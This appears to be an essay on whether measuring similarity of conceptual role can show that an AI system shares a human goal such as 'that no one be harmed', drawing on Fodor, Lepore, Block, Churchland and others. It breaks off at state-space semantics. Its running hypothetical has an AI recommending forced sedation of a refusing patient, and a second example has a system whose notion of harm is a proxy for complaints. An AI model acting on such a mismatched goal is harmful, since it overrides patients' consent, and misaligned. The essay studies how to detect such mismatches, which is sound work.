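# Measuring similarity of conceptual role between AI systems and humans as a test of shared goals

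## The problem the test is meant to solve

Comparing conceptual roles is a proposed way to find out whether two minds have the same goal. An experimenter presents the same words, pictures or situations to both, records how each arranges them, and computes how similar the two arrangements are. The idea grew out of a dispute in the philosophy of mind over whether people with different beliefs can ever think exactly the same thing. AI has made this dispute practical, because asking whether an AI system shares human goals means comparing a human mind with one (if it is a mind) that differs in much more than its beliefs.

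Suppose a person and an AI system would both describe their goal as "that no one be harmed." For months they agree on every case that comes up. Then a confused patient tries to walk out of a hospital at night, and the system recommends sedating him because a sedated man is less likely to fall. The person objects that drugging someone against his will is itself a harm. They may share a goal and disagree about how to reach it, or they may have had different goals all along that they described in the same words.

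The months of agreement do not settle whether the person and the system share the goal that no one be harmed. In ordinary life, too, it is often hard to tell a real disagreement from two people talking past each other. In *The Publicity of Concepts*, Misenheimer traces the difference in many such cases to whether the two people share a thought. So asking whether the person and the system share the goal means asking what would make the person's thought that no one be harmed the same thought as the system's.

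### Content, conceptual role and holism

*Content* is what a mental or computational state is about. The belief that it will snow and the wish that it would snow have the same content. Snow would make the belief true and satisfy the wish. *Concepts* (Glock, 2009) examines a theory on which concepts matter to beliefs and desires because they help determine these conditions of truth and satisfaction. *Goal content* is the state of affairs that a goal aims at, in this case a world in which no one is harmed. It does not include how strongly an agent pursues the goal or by what means. A nurse who would run into a burning ward and a chatbot that only declines to explain how to set fire to one could therefore have goals with the same content.

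*Conceptual role* is the pattern of causes, inferences and effects that a concept has within one system. When a person sees a burned hand, their concept of harm leads them to judge that someone is hurt, then to think that somebody may be to blame and to fetch cold water. *Holism* (Block 1998) starts with everything that causes a thought and everything the thought causes, then excludes whatever has nothing to do with meaning. For example, gloomy thoughts may weaken a person's immune system, but the resulting illness is not part of what the thoughts are about. *Role-based content* is the content that conceptual role determines, leaving aside what the concept refers to in the world.

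Philosophers also distinguish narrow from wide content. *Narrow content* depends only on what is inside the thinker's head, so exact physical duplicates must share it. *Wide content* also depends on the thinker's surroundings, for instance on which liquid fills the lakes where she learned the word "water".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014) distinguishes three positions on how much of a concept's role fixes its content. Atomists hold that none of it does, and that each word has its meaning independently of every other word. Molecularists hold that a word's meaning depends on a small group of other words, as "kill" depends on "cause" and "die". Holists hold that each concept's content depends on its links to all the system's other concepts. For a holist, the content of harm depends on its links to injury, consent and blame, and through those on its links to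 hospitals, promises and eventually every other concept the thinker has.

### The publicity objection

*Publicity* is the requirement that different thinkers be able to have the same concepts and thoughts. The logician Gottlob Frege wrote in 1892, in a footnote that Valente (2020), in *Thinking Alike*, discusses, that a thought can be "the common property of several thinkers". Jerry Fodor, the American philosopher who pressed the requirement hardest, made it one of his "not-negotiable" conditions on any theory of concepts. Concepts, as Glock quotes him, are "the sorts of things that lots of people can, and do, share". (Glock would rather say "shareability", on the ground that his nose is public too and he is relieved not to share it with anyone.)

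Duhau Girola (2012), in *The Myth of Concept Publicity*, gives the two usual reasons for holding that concepts are public, meaning that different people can share them, before arguing against those reasons. The first is that people seem to understand one another because they attach the same concepts to the same words. The second is that people often act from the same motives. For example, many customers walk to a sandwich shop because they are hungry and believe that it has sandwiches, and this is a single explanation of what they all do only if they all have the concept of a sandwich. Valente defines publicity through communication and understanding, since intuitions about those are firmer than intuitions about sameness of thought. A computer specialist and a layperson may agree that a floppy disk holds 1.44 megabytes, though the layperson knows only that megabytes measure the size of programs.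 It is hard to say whether they think the same thing, but it seems fairly clear that the layperson would understand the specialist's remark.

The objection to role-based content is that it makes publicity impossible. In outline:

1. Conceptual role fixes content.
2. No principled line separates the links that count towards content from the links that do not.
3. No two minds share all their links.
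4. So no two minds share any content.

Fodor, and later Fodor and Ernest Lepore, used the argument to reject its starting premise, that a thought's role fixes its content. They reasoned that the premise must be false because people obviously do share thoughts. A philosopher who wants to keep role-based content has to find a mistake in the argument or accept its conclusion.

The case for saying that role fixes content rests largely on cases like that of Oedipus, who wanted to marry Jocasta and did not want to marry his mother, although Jocasta was his mother. Senor (1992), in *Two-factor theories, meaning holism, and intentionalistic psychology*, points out that if content were only what a thought refers to, Oedipus would both want and not want the same thing. It is more natural to say that he had two desires with different contents. The two thoughts differed in role, since thinking of her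 as Jocasta led him to marry her and thinking of her as his mother would have stopped him. Goals of every kind work like this. A doctor who wants to give a patient the contents of the left-hand vial, and does not know that it holds poison, has no wish to poison anyone. An account of goals that could not separate those two aims would get the doctor's behaviour badly wrong.

Another argument is that people learn some concepts together. Block's example is physics, where nobody learns "force", "mass", "kinetic energy" and "momentum" one at a time from definitions in words they already know, because there are no such definitions. Students learn the terms together as they learn to solve problems. Harm looks similar, since children learn what it is in the same years as they learn about accidents, fault and saying sorry. LePore (1998), who opposed the idea that inferences make up at least part of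 meaning, described it as accepted "practically universally" in linguistics, philosophy and the cognitive sciences.

The claim that no principled line separates the links goes back to W. V. Quine's attack on the distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact. The link from "bachelor" to "unmarried" seems to be part of what the word means, while the link to "dislikes commitment" seems to be only a common belief about bachelors. Quine denied that this impression reflects any systematic difference, partly because experience never tests a statement alone. When an experiment contradicts a prediction, a scientist can give up the hypothesis, an assumption about the instruments, or in principle even a piece of mathematics. In the case of harm, the link from "he was killed" to "he was harmed" seems as central as any, yet an Epicurean who holds that death harms nobody appears to have the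 concept and to be saying something surprising with it.

Fodor thought that all arguments for holism share one pattern, which Senor sets out. The holist first argues that some of a belief's links help determine its content, and then that no principled difference separates those links from the others, so either all of them count or none do. Since some do, the holist concludes that all of them do.

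As Block says, this is a bad argument as it stands. There is no principled number of hairs at which a man stops being bald, but nobody concludes that all men are bald. A blurred line can still have clear cases on both sides. But Block adds that the argument is "onto something". Anyone who wants to keep only some of the links has to say how to choose them. If the choice depends on a distinction between meaning and fact, and that distinction doesn't exist, then blurring it doesn't help. Opinion has shifted somewhat since the 1990s. The October 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that philosophers have grown more hopeful about a workable version of the distinction, though it remains in dispute.

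A different argument reaches nearly the same conclusion without relying on any missing line. In *An Argument for Holism*, Block (1995) adapts an example from Hilary Putnam. He imagines twin boys, Bruce and Walter, in two parts of a country where everyone speaks the same English except for the word "grug", which refers to beer in Bruce's part and whiskey in Walter's. At ten, the boys are physical duplicates, and all either knows about grug is that it is a brownish liquid that makes grownups act funny. Because they are duplicates, they must attach the same narrow content to the word.

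By the age of twelve each boy has learned both dialects. Bruce knows that grug at home is cheap and comes in small cans, and that the neighbours' grug is expensive and comes in litre bottles. For him the two words now differ in content, just as "beer" and "whiskey" do for anyone else. The neighbours' "grug", as Bruce understands it, has the same content as "grug" has for Walter at home, so the boys' home words differ in content too. Those words had the same content when the boys were ten, and only ordinary learning has happened since, so that learning changed the content of at least one of them. Since the boys' cases are symmetrical, it changed both.

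This result is limited in two ways. Block claims only that *substantial* differences in belief change content, so a difference over one fact about beer may not change it. The argument also relies on the assumption that "same narrow content" is the same relation between two people as between two words in one person's head. Hartry Field, who had worked out much the same argument, preferred to give up that assumption rather than accept the conclusion. His option will matter to anyone who suspects that narrow contents in different people are only ever similar, never the same.

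Clearly, no two minds share all their links. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which "squirrel" connects to "animal", "animal" to "koala", and "koala" to "Australia", until every word is connected to every other. Someone who has read one more book about Australia than her neighbour therefore has a different concept of a squirrel. Much of the difference between two people is what philosophers call *collateral information*, meaning beliefs about a thing that vary between thinkers but intuitively should not change their concept of it. Learning that there are four elephants in the Seattle Zoo, for example, does not seem to change what anyone means by "elephant". Under holism, however, no belief is merely collateral, because every link affects the concept.

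The conclusion also depends on an assumption that the numbered steps leave out. Even if every link helps to determine content, it does not follow that every change in the links changes the content. A student's answers determine the grade, but one more wrong answer may not change it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, getting full holism from the interconnection of the links requires the further assumption that each difference in what determines meaning produces a difference in meaning. Philosophers who identify content with role are already committed to this assumption, but the objection is incomplete against those who say only that role determines content.

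### What would follow for disagreement, and for goals

Fodor and Lepore drew several consequences from holism, most of them odd enough to count against it by themselves. One is that nobody can change her mind about a single claim. If someone believes that Bernini stole the lead from the Pantheon and later decides that he did not, she changes the sentence's inferential links by rejecting it. If all those links count toward meaning, the sentence's meaning changes too, and she now rejects a different claim from the one she used to believe.

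This view also rules out disagreement. If one person accepts a sentence about the Pantheon's lead and another rejects it, they differ in a belief about lead, so they mean different things by "lead", and neither has denied what the other said. Agreement is ruled out too, because when they both say that lead is heavy, they are still using "lead" in two senses. A speaker could communicate a thought only to a listener with all the same beliefs, who would have nothing to learn from it.

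Fodor cared most about psychological laws. For example, a thirsty person who believes there is a glass of water in front of her will, other things being equal, try to drink from it. This generalisation requires many people to share that belief. If each person's belief about the glass has a different content, Senor observes, such a law will usually apply to only one person, once, and so will barely generalise. Jacob (2020), in *Coping with informational atomism*, gives this as one of Fodor's two reasons for rejecting holism. The other was that holism seemed to open the way to relativism, which Fodor found deeply offensive.

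On the laws, Block rightly points out that a psychologist can generalise over goals without naming any particular one. One such law is that, for any action and any goal, an agent who wants the goal and believes the action is required for it will try to perform the action. This law is true of everyone even if, as Block notes, no two agents ever have exactly the same goal. Physics similarly has no special law about large slippery rocks on mountain tops, because its general laws cover them.

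This answer is not enough for the person and the AI system. An observer can use it to explain what each of them does in terms of that agent's own goal, whatever it is, but not to say that the two goals match. Yet anyone deciding whether to leave the system alone on a hospital ward at night needs to know whether the two share one particular goal. "The AI shares our goal" attributes the same content to two parties, and holism rules out that kind of statement.

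Applied to goals, the objection implies that no two agents could want the same thing. "The AI shares our goal" would never be strictly true. Even two nurses on the same ward would not share a goal, so there would be no common human goal for "our" to refer to. An AI system would not even keep its own goal through further training, since training changes the inferences it draws. Similarly, a person would no longer have the same goal after reading a leaflet on drug interactions.

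The most serious practical problem is that every system gets the same verdict. One system might weigh injury, fear and loss of freedom much as a careful nurse does. Another might have learned to treat "harm" as whatever leads to a written complaint. Neither would count as sharing the nurse's goal, because each differs from the nurse in at least one conceptual link, so the verdict would not reflect the difference between them that people care about.

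Some philosophers are ready to give up strict publicity, the requirement that different people have identical concepts. Duhau Girola argues that a theory must distinguish concepts finely to explain Oedipus and coarsely to make them public, and that no theory can do both. She keeps the explanation of Oedipus and gives up publicity, at least in the strict sense, which she thinks is a less serious loss than it sounds. Pessin (1995), in *In Defense of Conceptual Holism*, similarly argues that holism has these problems in principle but can avoid them in practice. Giving up strict publicity is sensible as long as something other than identical concepts can serve the same purpose in practice, which is easy to believe for two people.

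### Why the human and AI case is harder

Two people who argue about harm have bodies that bruise in the same way. They see and hear over roughly the same range, their brains have the same basic structure, and as children they were both picked up when they fell. Their concepts differ mostly in collateral information. Between a person and an AI system, the conceptual roles themselves differ much more.

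Functional role, as Block describes it, includes links to inputs and outputs, so a difference in senses or body is already a difference in role. In Block's example, one person says "damn" when in pain and another says "darn". If the choice of word can matter to their mental lives, then even this small difference forces a theory that counts every mentally significant response to assign them different states of pain. A system that has learned only from text differs from both people far more than they differ from each other. Its concept of harm, if it has one, is connected to the words "bruise" and "sting" but not to actual bruises or stings. Cameras and microphones would give it sensory inputs, but a fall still could not hurt it.

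AI systems and brains also differ in architecture, so an investigator cannot compare them part by part and list the links they share. *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning* (Grindrod, Porter and Hansen, 2024) describes how a simple language network called Word2vec represents a word. The network learns to predict a missing word from its neighbours by adjusting the strengths of its internal connections. If its middle layer has 300 units, each word ends up as a list of 300 numbers. Nothing in a brain corresponds to the 57th number on that list. For the large models behind current chatbots, Grindrod and colleagues write that it is difficult to say much about what the separate dimensions stand for.

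Language models also learn concepts differently from people. They start from the distributional hypothesis, which holds that words with similar meanings appear in similar contexts. In Grindrod and colleagues' toy example, "dog" occurs near "paws" 50 times, "cat" 48 times and "bird" never, so "dog" and "cat" are placed close together. This kind of meaning is holistic, since a word's position consists of its relations to other words. Chatbots then go through further training, often with human feedback, which moves them away from purely distributional meaning. A person learns about harm from a few thousand conversations and some memorable injuries, whereas a model may have taken in more tort law, pharmacology and war reporting than anyone could read in a lifetime. In a holistic account, all of that material shapes the model's concept of harm.

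Some critics doubt that statistics of this kind amount to meaning at all, and Grindrod and colleagues set that doubt aside without claiming to answer it. If the critics are right, the system has no goal content for a person to share. Even if it has some, the publicity objection is stronger for a person and an AI system than for two people. The usual reply is that any differences are small and peripheral, and nobody has established that for a person and an AI system.

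### The circularity charge

The obvious reply is that the person and the system share most of their beliefs about harm, and that this is enough even if they disagree about some things. Both believe, for example, that burns are harmful, that harming someone requires a justification, and that children are easier to harm than adults.

A holist is not entitled to say this. Counting "burns are harmful" as a belief that the two share assumes that they mean the same by "burn" and by "harmful". But whether they mean the same by "harmful" was the original question. The same problem arises for "burn", because its content depends on all of its links, including those to harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a married couple's concept of a cat. Husband and wife seem to mean nearly the same by "cat" because both believe that cats are mammals and make good pets, but that comparison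 assumes that they agree on what a mammal is and what a pet is.

If the beliefs on the list are themselves only similar, their similarity has to be explained in the same way. The two beliefs about burns are similar because most of the beliefs connected with burns are similar, and so on through the whole web, without ever reaching a pair of beliefs that anyone has compared directly. The comparison can start only if some contents are identical, and in that case holism is false.

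The charge is serious, but it applies only to measures of similarity that count shared beliefs, because counting beliefs requires first identifying them by their content. A measure that identified the items it compares in some other way would avoid the charge, at least at this step. For example, an experimenter can show a photograph of a burned hand to a person and to an AI system and know that it is the same photograph without knowing how either interprets it.

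### Ways out

Philosophers who want to keep some link between role and content have five standard replies to the publicity objection:

- Only a privileged subset of inferences fixes content, so two minds share the concept of harm if they share those few.
- Reference is a second factor in content alongside role, and two agents want the same thing when their concepts pick out the same events in the world.
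- Context decides which beliefs matter, so that two thinkers who differ overall may match exactly on the few beliefs relevant to the task at hand.
- Community norms fix content, and the members of a community share concepts because the same standards of correct use apply to all of them.
- Similarity of content is enough, and identity was too much to ask for.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds problems with all of these and suggests that they may do better in combination. The test develops the last of them, partly because the others are awkward to apply to an AI system. Someone would have to name the privileged inferences, find out what the system's concept refers to, or decide whether a machine belongs to the community whose norms count.

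Gilbert Harman (1973) and Block (1986) proposed similarity as a reply to holism's problems, but in 1998 Block still conceded that nobody had made specific suggestions about what the dimensions of similarity were or how they related to one another. Paul Churchland tried to supply such suggestions by proposing to compare the positions of concepts in neural networks. Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, attacked both his proposal and the general idea that similarity can stand in for identity.

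There is some evidence that a holistic system need not be as unstable as the objection suggests. Grindrod and colleagues built two small language models and looked at how they changed as text was added. They built the simpler one from Gertrude Stein's novel *The Making of Americans*, which is about 522,000 words long, and then added an Ernest Hemingway story of just under 1,500 words. The other was a Word2vec model of Wikipedia and the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*. They looked at how far words moved relative to one another, since a change that shifts every word together leaves the relations between them the same. New text did move words, but the more often and the more consistently a word occurred, the less it moved.

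So a web in which everything depends on everything else can take in new material without coming apart, and common words hold their places best. That is encouraging about a word like "harm". The finding concerns one model as it grows, though, and a person and an AI system were never the same model to begin with. To compare those two, the test goes through these steps:

1. Decide whether similar content, short of identical content, is enough for two agents to share a goal.
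2. Present one *probe set* (the same words, images or situations) to both systems, and use a *similarity measure*, a formula that turns their responses into a score, to say how alike their arrangements are.
3. Apply *calibration*, which means rescaling the score so that zero stands for no more agreement than chance would give.
4. Obtain comparable responses from people, so that one of the two systems is human.
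5. Work out which concept in one system corresponds to which in the other without relying on shared labels.
6. Check that the matched states do the same work in both systems.
7. Apply the comparison to the concepts that make up a goal, such as the goal that no one be harmed.

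## Deciding whether similar content is enough

Suppose a similarity measure gives the person's goal and the AI system's goal a score of 0.9, where 1 is a perfect match. The tester then knows that the goals are alike to some extent, but the people who run the hospital wanted to know whether they were the same. Even two nurses' goals would be unlikely to score exactly 1. So before measuring anything, the tester has to decide whether "a similar goal" can serve the purposes for which people ordinarily use "the same goal".

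Fodor and Lepore thought it could not. They complained that philosophers who favour similarity of meaning rarely explain what they would use it for, and simply assume that it can go wherever a theory used to have sameness of meaning. They listed four jobs that a theory of meaning ought to do and argued that similarity would probably fail at each, even if somebody worked out how to measure it. (They also denied that anybody had, Churchland included.)

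### Truth, composition and translation

One job of a theory of meaning is to give the conditions under which a sentence is true. "Nixon is dead" is true if and only if Nixon is dead, and an ordinary theory gets this result by pairing "is dead" with the property of being dead. A theory built on similarity would presumably pair it with a range of properties similar to being dead. Lying comatose on one's deathbed is pretty similar to being dead, so the theory would count "Nixon is dead" as true while Nixon was still alive. Unlike expressions with the same meaning, expressions with similar meanings usually don't apply to exactly the same things. Settling for rough truth doesn't help either. As Fodor and Lepore point out, a dog resembles a cat, but someone who calls a dog a cat has not said anything close to the truth.

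Goals have satisfaction conditions just as sentences have truth conditions, so the same argument applies to goals. Suppose the system's goal is that no one be injured and the person's goal is that no one be harmed. These goals are similar, but a ward full of patients sedated against their will could completely satisfy the system's goal and not the person's.

A tester of goals can say more about similarity than a theorist of meaning can. The *extension* of an expression is the set of things it applies to. Fodor and Lepore could not see how anyone would measure the similarity of two extensions, because the members of two sets can resemble each other even when the sets don't overlap. Male college seniors resemble female college seniors far more than they resemble rocks, but the set of male seniors overlaps with neither. For goals, the relevant measure is overlap. A tester can list 200 ways a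 night on the ward might turn out and count how many satisfy both goals or neither. If the count is 190, the goals are still not the same, but the tester has ten outcomes to examine more closely.

*Compositionality* is the principle that the meaning of a complex expression depends on the meanings of its parts and how they fit together. It explains why someone who knows "green" and "cat" can understand "green cat" without having heard the phrase before. Fodor and Lepore take it to require that whatever is part of a word's meaning is also part of the meaning of any longer expression containing that word. They then replace "is part of" with "is similar to part of" to get a principle they call S3, that anything similar to part of a word's meaning is also similar to part of the meaning of any longer expression containing that word.

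They consider S3 plainly false. Cats and leopards are both felines, so "cat" is close in meaning to one component of "the leopard is on the mat". Leopards and explosions are both dangerous, so the leopard sentence also has a component close in meaning to one in "the explosion caused a lot of damage". But nothing in the explosion sentence is similar in meaning to "cat".

The example doesn't quite fit S3, because the sentence about the leopard is not part of the sentence about the explosion. And if "leopard" has exactly the same meaning in every sentence, then anything similar to that meaning is similar to part of every sentence containing "leopard". The example does show that A can be similar to B, and B to C, while A is nothing like C. That would be a problem for a theory on which the meaning of one speaker's "leopard" is only similar from one sentence to the next, because the differences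 could add up. A more modest view avoids this problem by holding that each speaker's words keep their meanings and are merely similar in meaning only between speakers.

Holists have also had to defend the claim that the conceptual role of a phrase can be built from the roles of its words. People infer "weighs less than three ounces" from "is a pet fish", but not from "is a pet" or "is a fish". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Block answers that the role of "pet" may simply include "weighs less than three ounces if it's a fish". The encyclopedia also notes that theories tying "dog" to the set of dogs have so far been noticeably more productive than theories tying it to inferences.

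Even on the modest view, a small difference between two concepts can make a large difference between the goals built from them. The goal that no one be harmed on the ward tonight concerns everything that happens there. Suppose the person and the system agree about whether an event harmed someone 99% of the time, their disagreements fall at random, and 100 events happen in a night. The chance that they agree about all 100 is 0.99^100, or about 37%. On nearly two nights in three, at least one event will count as harm for only one of them. So a tester who finds that their concepts of harm are similar still has to compare their goals.

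Translation looks more promising for similarity, since repeated translation can drift from the original, just as a chain of similarities can. Fodor and Lepore reply that a language has infinitely many sentences, so a finite translation manual has to list pairs of words, such as "chat" and "cat", and give rules for building sentences from them. Such rules work only if both languages are compositional, so this argument depends on the previous one, and a defender of the modest view can give the same answer. Each language can be exactly compositional even if the word pairs match imperfectly, although some translated sentences will then differ more from the originals than any of their words do.

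Drift matters in practice because developers keep replacing AI systems. If version 1 is similar to the nurse and every later version is similar to the one before, version 10 may still not be very similar to the nurse. But the drift is limited if the tester uses the same situations and the same kind of judgement throughout. If each comparison in the chain finds disagreement on at most 5% of the situations, version 10 can disagree with the nurse on at most 50%. The leopard example has no such limit because the kind of similarity changes halfway, from being feline to being dangerous.

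### The practical syllogism

The remaining job is *intentional explanation*, which means explaining what someone does by what they want and believe. Fodor and Lepore use a pattern known as the practical syllogism:

1. An agent wants P.
2. The agent believes that P will not come about unless Q does.
3. The agent believes that Q depends on an action that it is able to perform.
4. So, other things being equal, the agent tries to bring about Q.

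For example, a nurse raises a bed rail because she wants a patient to stay in bed, believes that he won't unless someone raises the rail, and knows that she can raise it. Her desire and belief explain her action only because the same proposition, that the patient stays in bed, occurs in both.

Suppose instead that the contents of the desire and the belief are merely similar. A woman wants a diamond, and she believes that she won't get an imitation diamond unless she goes to the costume jeweller on the corner. If similarity were enough, the syllogism would predict that she goes there. But she may not want an imitation diamond (Fodor and Lepore call them "zerkons"), even though it is designed to be similar to a real one. Fodor and Lepore also point out that Chateau Rothschild is not so different from "Chateau Plonk", yet many people will pay more for the first than they would ever pay for the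 second.

Fodor and Lepore think that responding very differently to similar situations is a large part of what cognition is for. For example, a landscape with a hungry tiger in it can look much like one without, partly because stripes camouflage the tiger, but the two call for very different responses.

Unlike identical things, similar things are always similar in some respect, and which respect it is can affect what someone does. Imitation diamonds sparkle like real ones, so a theatre's costume department can use either. But a pawnbroker will pay less for the imitations, which matters to someone saving for her old age.

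Grindrod and colleagues, who defend similarity of meaning, accept that anyone who does so must say in what respect two meanings have to be similar. Otherwise every conversation would count as successful, since any two meanings are similar in some way. The same goes for goals. The goal that no one be harmed is similar to the goal that everyone be harmed, since both concern harm and everyone.

A related difficulty is that explanations also have to hold in circumstances that didn't occur. Identical contents would be identical in any circumstances, but a similarity may depend on the circumstances. For example, a system might aim to prevent written complaints on a ward where every injured patient writes one. Its goal is satisfied on the same nights as the nurse's goal of preventing injuries. But if the patients had been too confused to write, the system's goal could have been satisfied while patients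 were being hurt.

### One agent or two

All of the shopping examples concern a single agent. The woman at the jeweller's has both the desire and the belief, and her behaviour makes sense only if "diamond" has the same content in both. Holists can accept this by saying that her concept of a diamond has one role at any one time, and that her desire and belief both involve that concept. Its content is then constant within her even if nobody else has exactly the same concept. The practical syllogism still applies to everyone, with each agent supplying its own P. So the argument shows that content has to stay the same within an agent, but not that different agents must share it.

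Comparing two agents involves a different inference:

1. The person wants P.
2. The system wants something similar to P.
3. The person, wanting P, tries to bring about Q.
4. So the system will try to bring about Q.

Anyone who leaves the system to act in the person's place relies on an inference like this, and it is invalid. In the case of the confused patient, Q might be having someone sit with him until morning. The person wants the patient not to be harmed, counts forced sedation as harm, and sees no other way to prevent harm. The system wants the patient not to be injured, and a sedative would achieve that. The two goals could be alike in nearly every respect and still lead to different actions because they differ on whether overriding the patient's refusal counts as harm.

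Fodor and Lepore's argument applies fully here, even if each agent's own content stays constant. The inference can also fail when the two agents have identical goals but different beliefs about what sedatives do. An experimenter can reduce that problem by giving both agents the same facts about the drug.

### What the replies recover

Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, followed Harman in proposing to replace the choice between same and different meaning with a "multidimensional gradient of similarity of meaning". Block hoped this would work as well as decision theory's replacement of all-or-nothing belief with degrees of belief. But degrees of belief are useful because decision theory has an exact rule for combining them with the value of each outcome to reach a choice, and similarity of content has no comparable rule. Block described his account as more a framework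 for a theory than a theory. He was right to want several dimensions, though, because two concepts of harm can be close on injury and far apart on consent, and a single score would hide that difference.

Block also had an answer to the argument from truth conditions. In his *two-factor theory*, a thought has a conceptual role inside the head and, separately, a reference in the world. "Nixon is dead" gets its truth conditions from what its words refer to, so only the role has to be a matter of degree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor and Lepore asked what would keep the two factors matched, and why a thought could not have the role of "water" but refer to the number four.

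Two agents' goals can match in conceptual role but differ in what they refer to. Block observes that two lunatics who both say "I am Napoleon" have, in one sense, the same delusion, although each has it about a different man. Similarly, two agents who each want "that I not get the blame" could have concepts with perfectly matching roles, but their goals conflict if one of them has to take the blame. A tester who measures only role would miss this conflict, so the tester also has to check what the concepts refer to.

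Another reply is that Fodor's requirement that concepts be public is too strong. Lalumera (2005), in *Are Concepts Public?*, distinguishes three ways two people might share a concept. Their concepts might have the same reference and the same *cognitive content*, which is whatever distinguishes two concepts of the same thing, such as the morning star and the evening star. They might have the same reference but only similar cognitive content. Or they might share only the reference, as when two people can both recognise the Eiffel Tower but know quite different things about it. Fodor's argument requires the first and strongest kind of sharing.

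In *Putting Concepts to Work*, Prinz and Clark see thinking as always tied to doing, and they want to explain coordinated behaviour. People point to the same animal when they say "mule", and they go to chiropractors when their backs hurt. In a passage that Lalumera quotes, Prinz and Clark write that none of this requires perfectly identical concepts. This seems right, and it answers the argument from truth conditions, because the reference stays the same. It answers the argument from intentional explanation only for rough regularities of this kind, and not for the case of the two wines, where a small difference in content makes a large difference in what people do.

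Fodor replied with the circularity objection, which applies only if similarity consists in shared beliefs. Lalumera argues that it need not, because people also sort things using stored images and percepts, which can be alike without any concepts being identical. Pollock (2020), whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists among the defenders of similarity, likewise compares concepts through the perceptual representations connected to them. This avoids the circularity but doesn't answer the four arguments, which already grant that similarity makes sense. It also helps least with a system trained only on text, which has no percept of a bruise to compare.

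Lalumera also explains why people's concepts are usually similar. By talking to one another, people exchange information about the same things and gradually come to think of them in similar ways. Language models have learned from an enormous amount of this talk, which is some reason to expect their concepts to resemble human ones. But people also start with similar senses, and a tester would have to find out how similar talk can make concepts without them.

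Akeel Bilgrami's approach keeps the idea that two people can mean exactly the same thing, but only within a particular context. In the encyclopedia's example, two people have very different beliefs about sugar overall. When one offers the other some for her coffee, only a few of those beliefs matter, such as that sugar is sweet, and both people have them. So they mean the same thing by "sugar" in that context. Where this approach works, it answers all four arguments, because the contents are identical within the context.

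Bilgrami's approach works least well when people disagree. The person and the system disagree about whether a patient's refusal is relevant to harm, so they do not bring the same beliefs to the conversation. Bilgrami can leave the disputed belief out of the shared content, but as the encyclopedia notes, what remains is less suited to explaining behaviour, because each party may well act on the disputed belief. The approach works better as a supplement to similarity. Someone who has never visited Omaha shares few beliefs about it with someone who grew up there, but the two may share nearly all the beliefs that matter for catching a flight there. A tester can likewise limit a comparison to the beliefs that matter for a particular purpose.

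*Relational accounts* look for a link between two thinkers rather than an item they both have. In *The Publicity of Thought*, Onofri (2017) holds that two thoughts are the same when their thinkers know that the thoughts ascribe the same property to the same thing, or when a chain of such links connects them. In *Structuring Thought*, Gifford (2016) goes further and argues that there is no good reason to require shared concepts. He instead treats different thinkers' concepts as counterparts.

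Onofri adapts a case from Brian Loar. Paul fully understands the English word "arthritis". In France he learns the word "arthrite" but doesn't realise it names the same disease. He comes to believe he has "arthrite" in his thigh, which is medically impossible. He then discusses his ankles with a doctor in French. Paul's "arthritis" concept is more like the doctor's concept than his "arthrite" concept is. But the thought he shares with the doctor involves his "arthrite" concept, because he defers to the doctor on what that word covers. Onofri thinks a link of this kind overrides similarity of inferences.

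This answers the argument from truth conditions, since linked thoughts must be about the same thing, and it explains well how people understand each other. It does not answer the argument from intentional explanation, and Onofri lists how to explain behaviour among the matters still to be worked out. A system that deferred to the nurse about what counts as harm might share her thought even if most of its own inferences about harm were wrong. Sharing her thought in this way would be a reason to let her correct the system, but not to trust what it does before she arrives.

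### A standard for the tester

These replies show that similar content can be quite useful, but none of them shows that a similar goal is interchangeable with the same goal. If similarity is always similarity in some respect, a tester can name the respects. A workable standard would count two agents' goals as similar enough for a particular purpose if, in each named respect, the agents' judgements agree to a stated degree over a stated range of situations.

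For the hospital, the respects compared might include which physical injuries count as harm, whether treatment against a patient's will counts, how bad injury and forced treatment are relative to each other, and whether harm to staff matters too. The tester chooses respects in which a difference would change what someone does on the ward. The person and the system don't need the same concept of consent, because whether the patient said no is a fact about the situation that the tester can include in the description they both read.

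The tester should set the required degree of agreement separately for each respect in which the system and the person are compared. Suppose that the patient refuses treatment in 10 of 200 test situations, and that the person's judgement depends on the refusal in all ten. A system that ignores refusals but matches the person everywhere else will agree on 190 of the 200 situations, or 95%, but on none of the ten with a refusal. The tester can check this more directly with pairs of situations that are identical except that the patient accepts the sedative in one and refuses it in the other. If the person's judgement changes between them and the system's does not, the tester has found a respect in which they differ. If the system counts the forced sedation as a harm but recommends it as the lesser one, the difference is in how bad it judges that harm to be.

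The range might be night shifts with adult patients and the drugs the ward already stocks. A good result in that range would not cover a children's ward or a system with new powers.

Fodor and Lepore could object that choosing the respects in which content must be similar brings back the old problem of deciding which links between concepts count towards meaning. That would be a fair objection to a theory of meaning, which needs a principled choice that holds for everyone. A tester needs only a choice that suits one use of the system, and can revise it when the system does something unexpected. Whether "the system shares our goal" is true then depends on the use, so the same system could meet the standard for a hospital but not the one for a prison.

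In the running example, the months of agreement may have shown only that the person and the system judge injuries alike. Suppose testing on refusals then goes as badly as the sedation episode suggests. The tester would report that the system agrees with the person about injuries to adult patients at night but gives no weight to a patient's refusal. The ward manager could reasonably let the system watch for falls while leaving decisions about sedatives to the staff.

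## The basic procedure of comparing distances

To compare conceptual roles, the hospital's tester has to look at how the person and the AI system each arrange their concepts internally, as well as how often their answers about test situations agree. Two systems can give the same answers for different reasons, which is why the months of agreement settled so little. The usual method for comparing internal arrangements comes from work in the 1990s on very small artificial neural networks.

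A network of this kind has layers of simple units joined by connections of different strengths. An input activates the units of the first layer to various degrees. Activation then passes through a middle or *hidden* layer to the output units, which give the network's answer. During training, a procedure called backpropagation adjusts the connection strengths until most of the answers are right. Nobody specifies what the hidden units should respond to, so any order among their responses comes from training.

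### State-space semantics

If a hidden layer has three units, its activation pattern for an input is a list of three numbers, which specify a point in a three-dimensional space. A layer's *state space* contains all its possible activation patterns and has one dimension for each unit. According to Churchland's *state-space semantics*, the content of an activation pattern depends on its position in such a space, so patterns close together have similar content.

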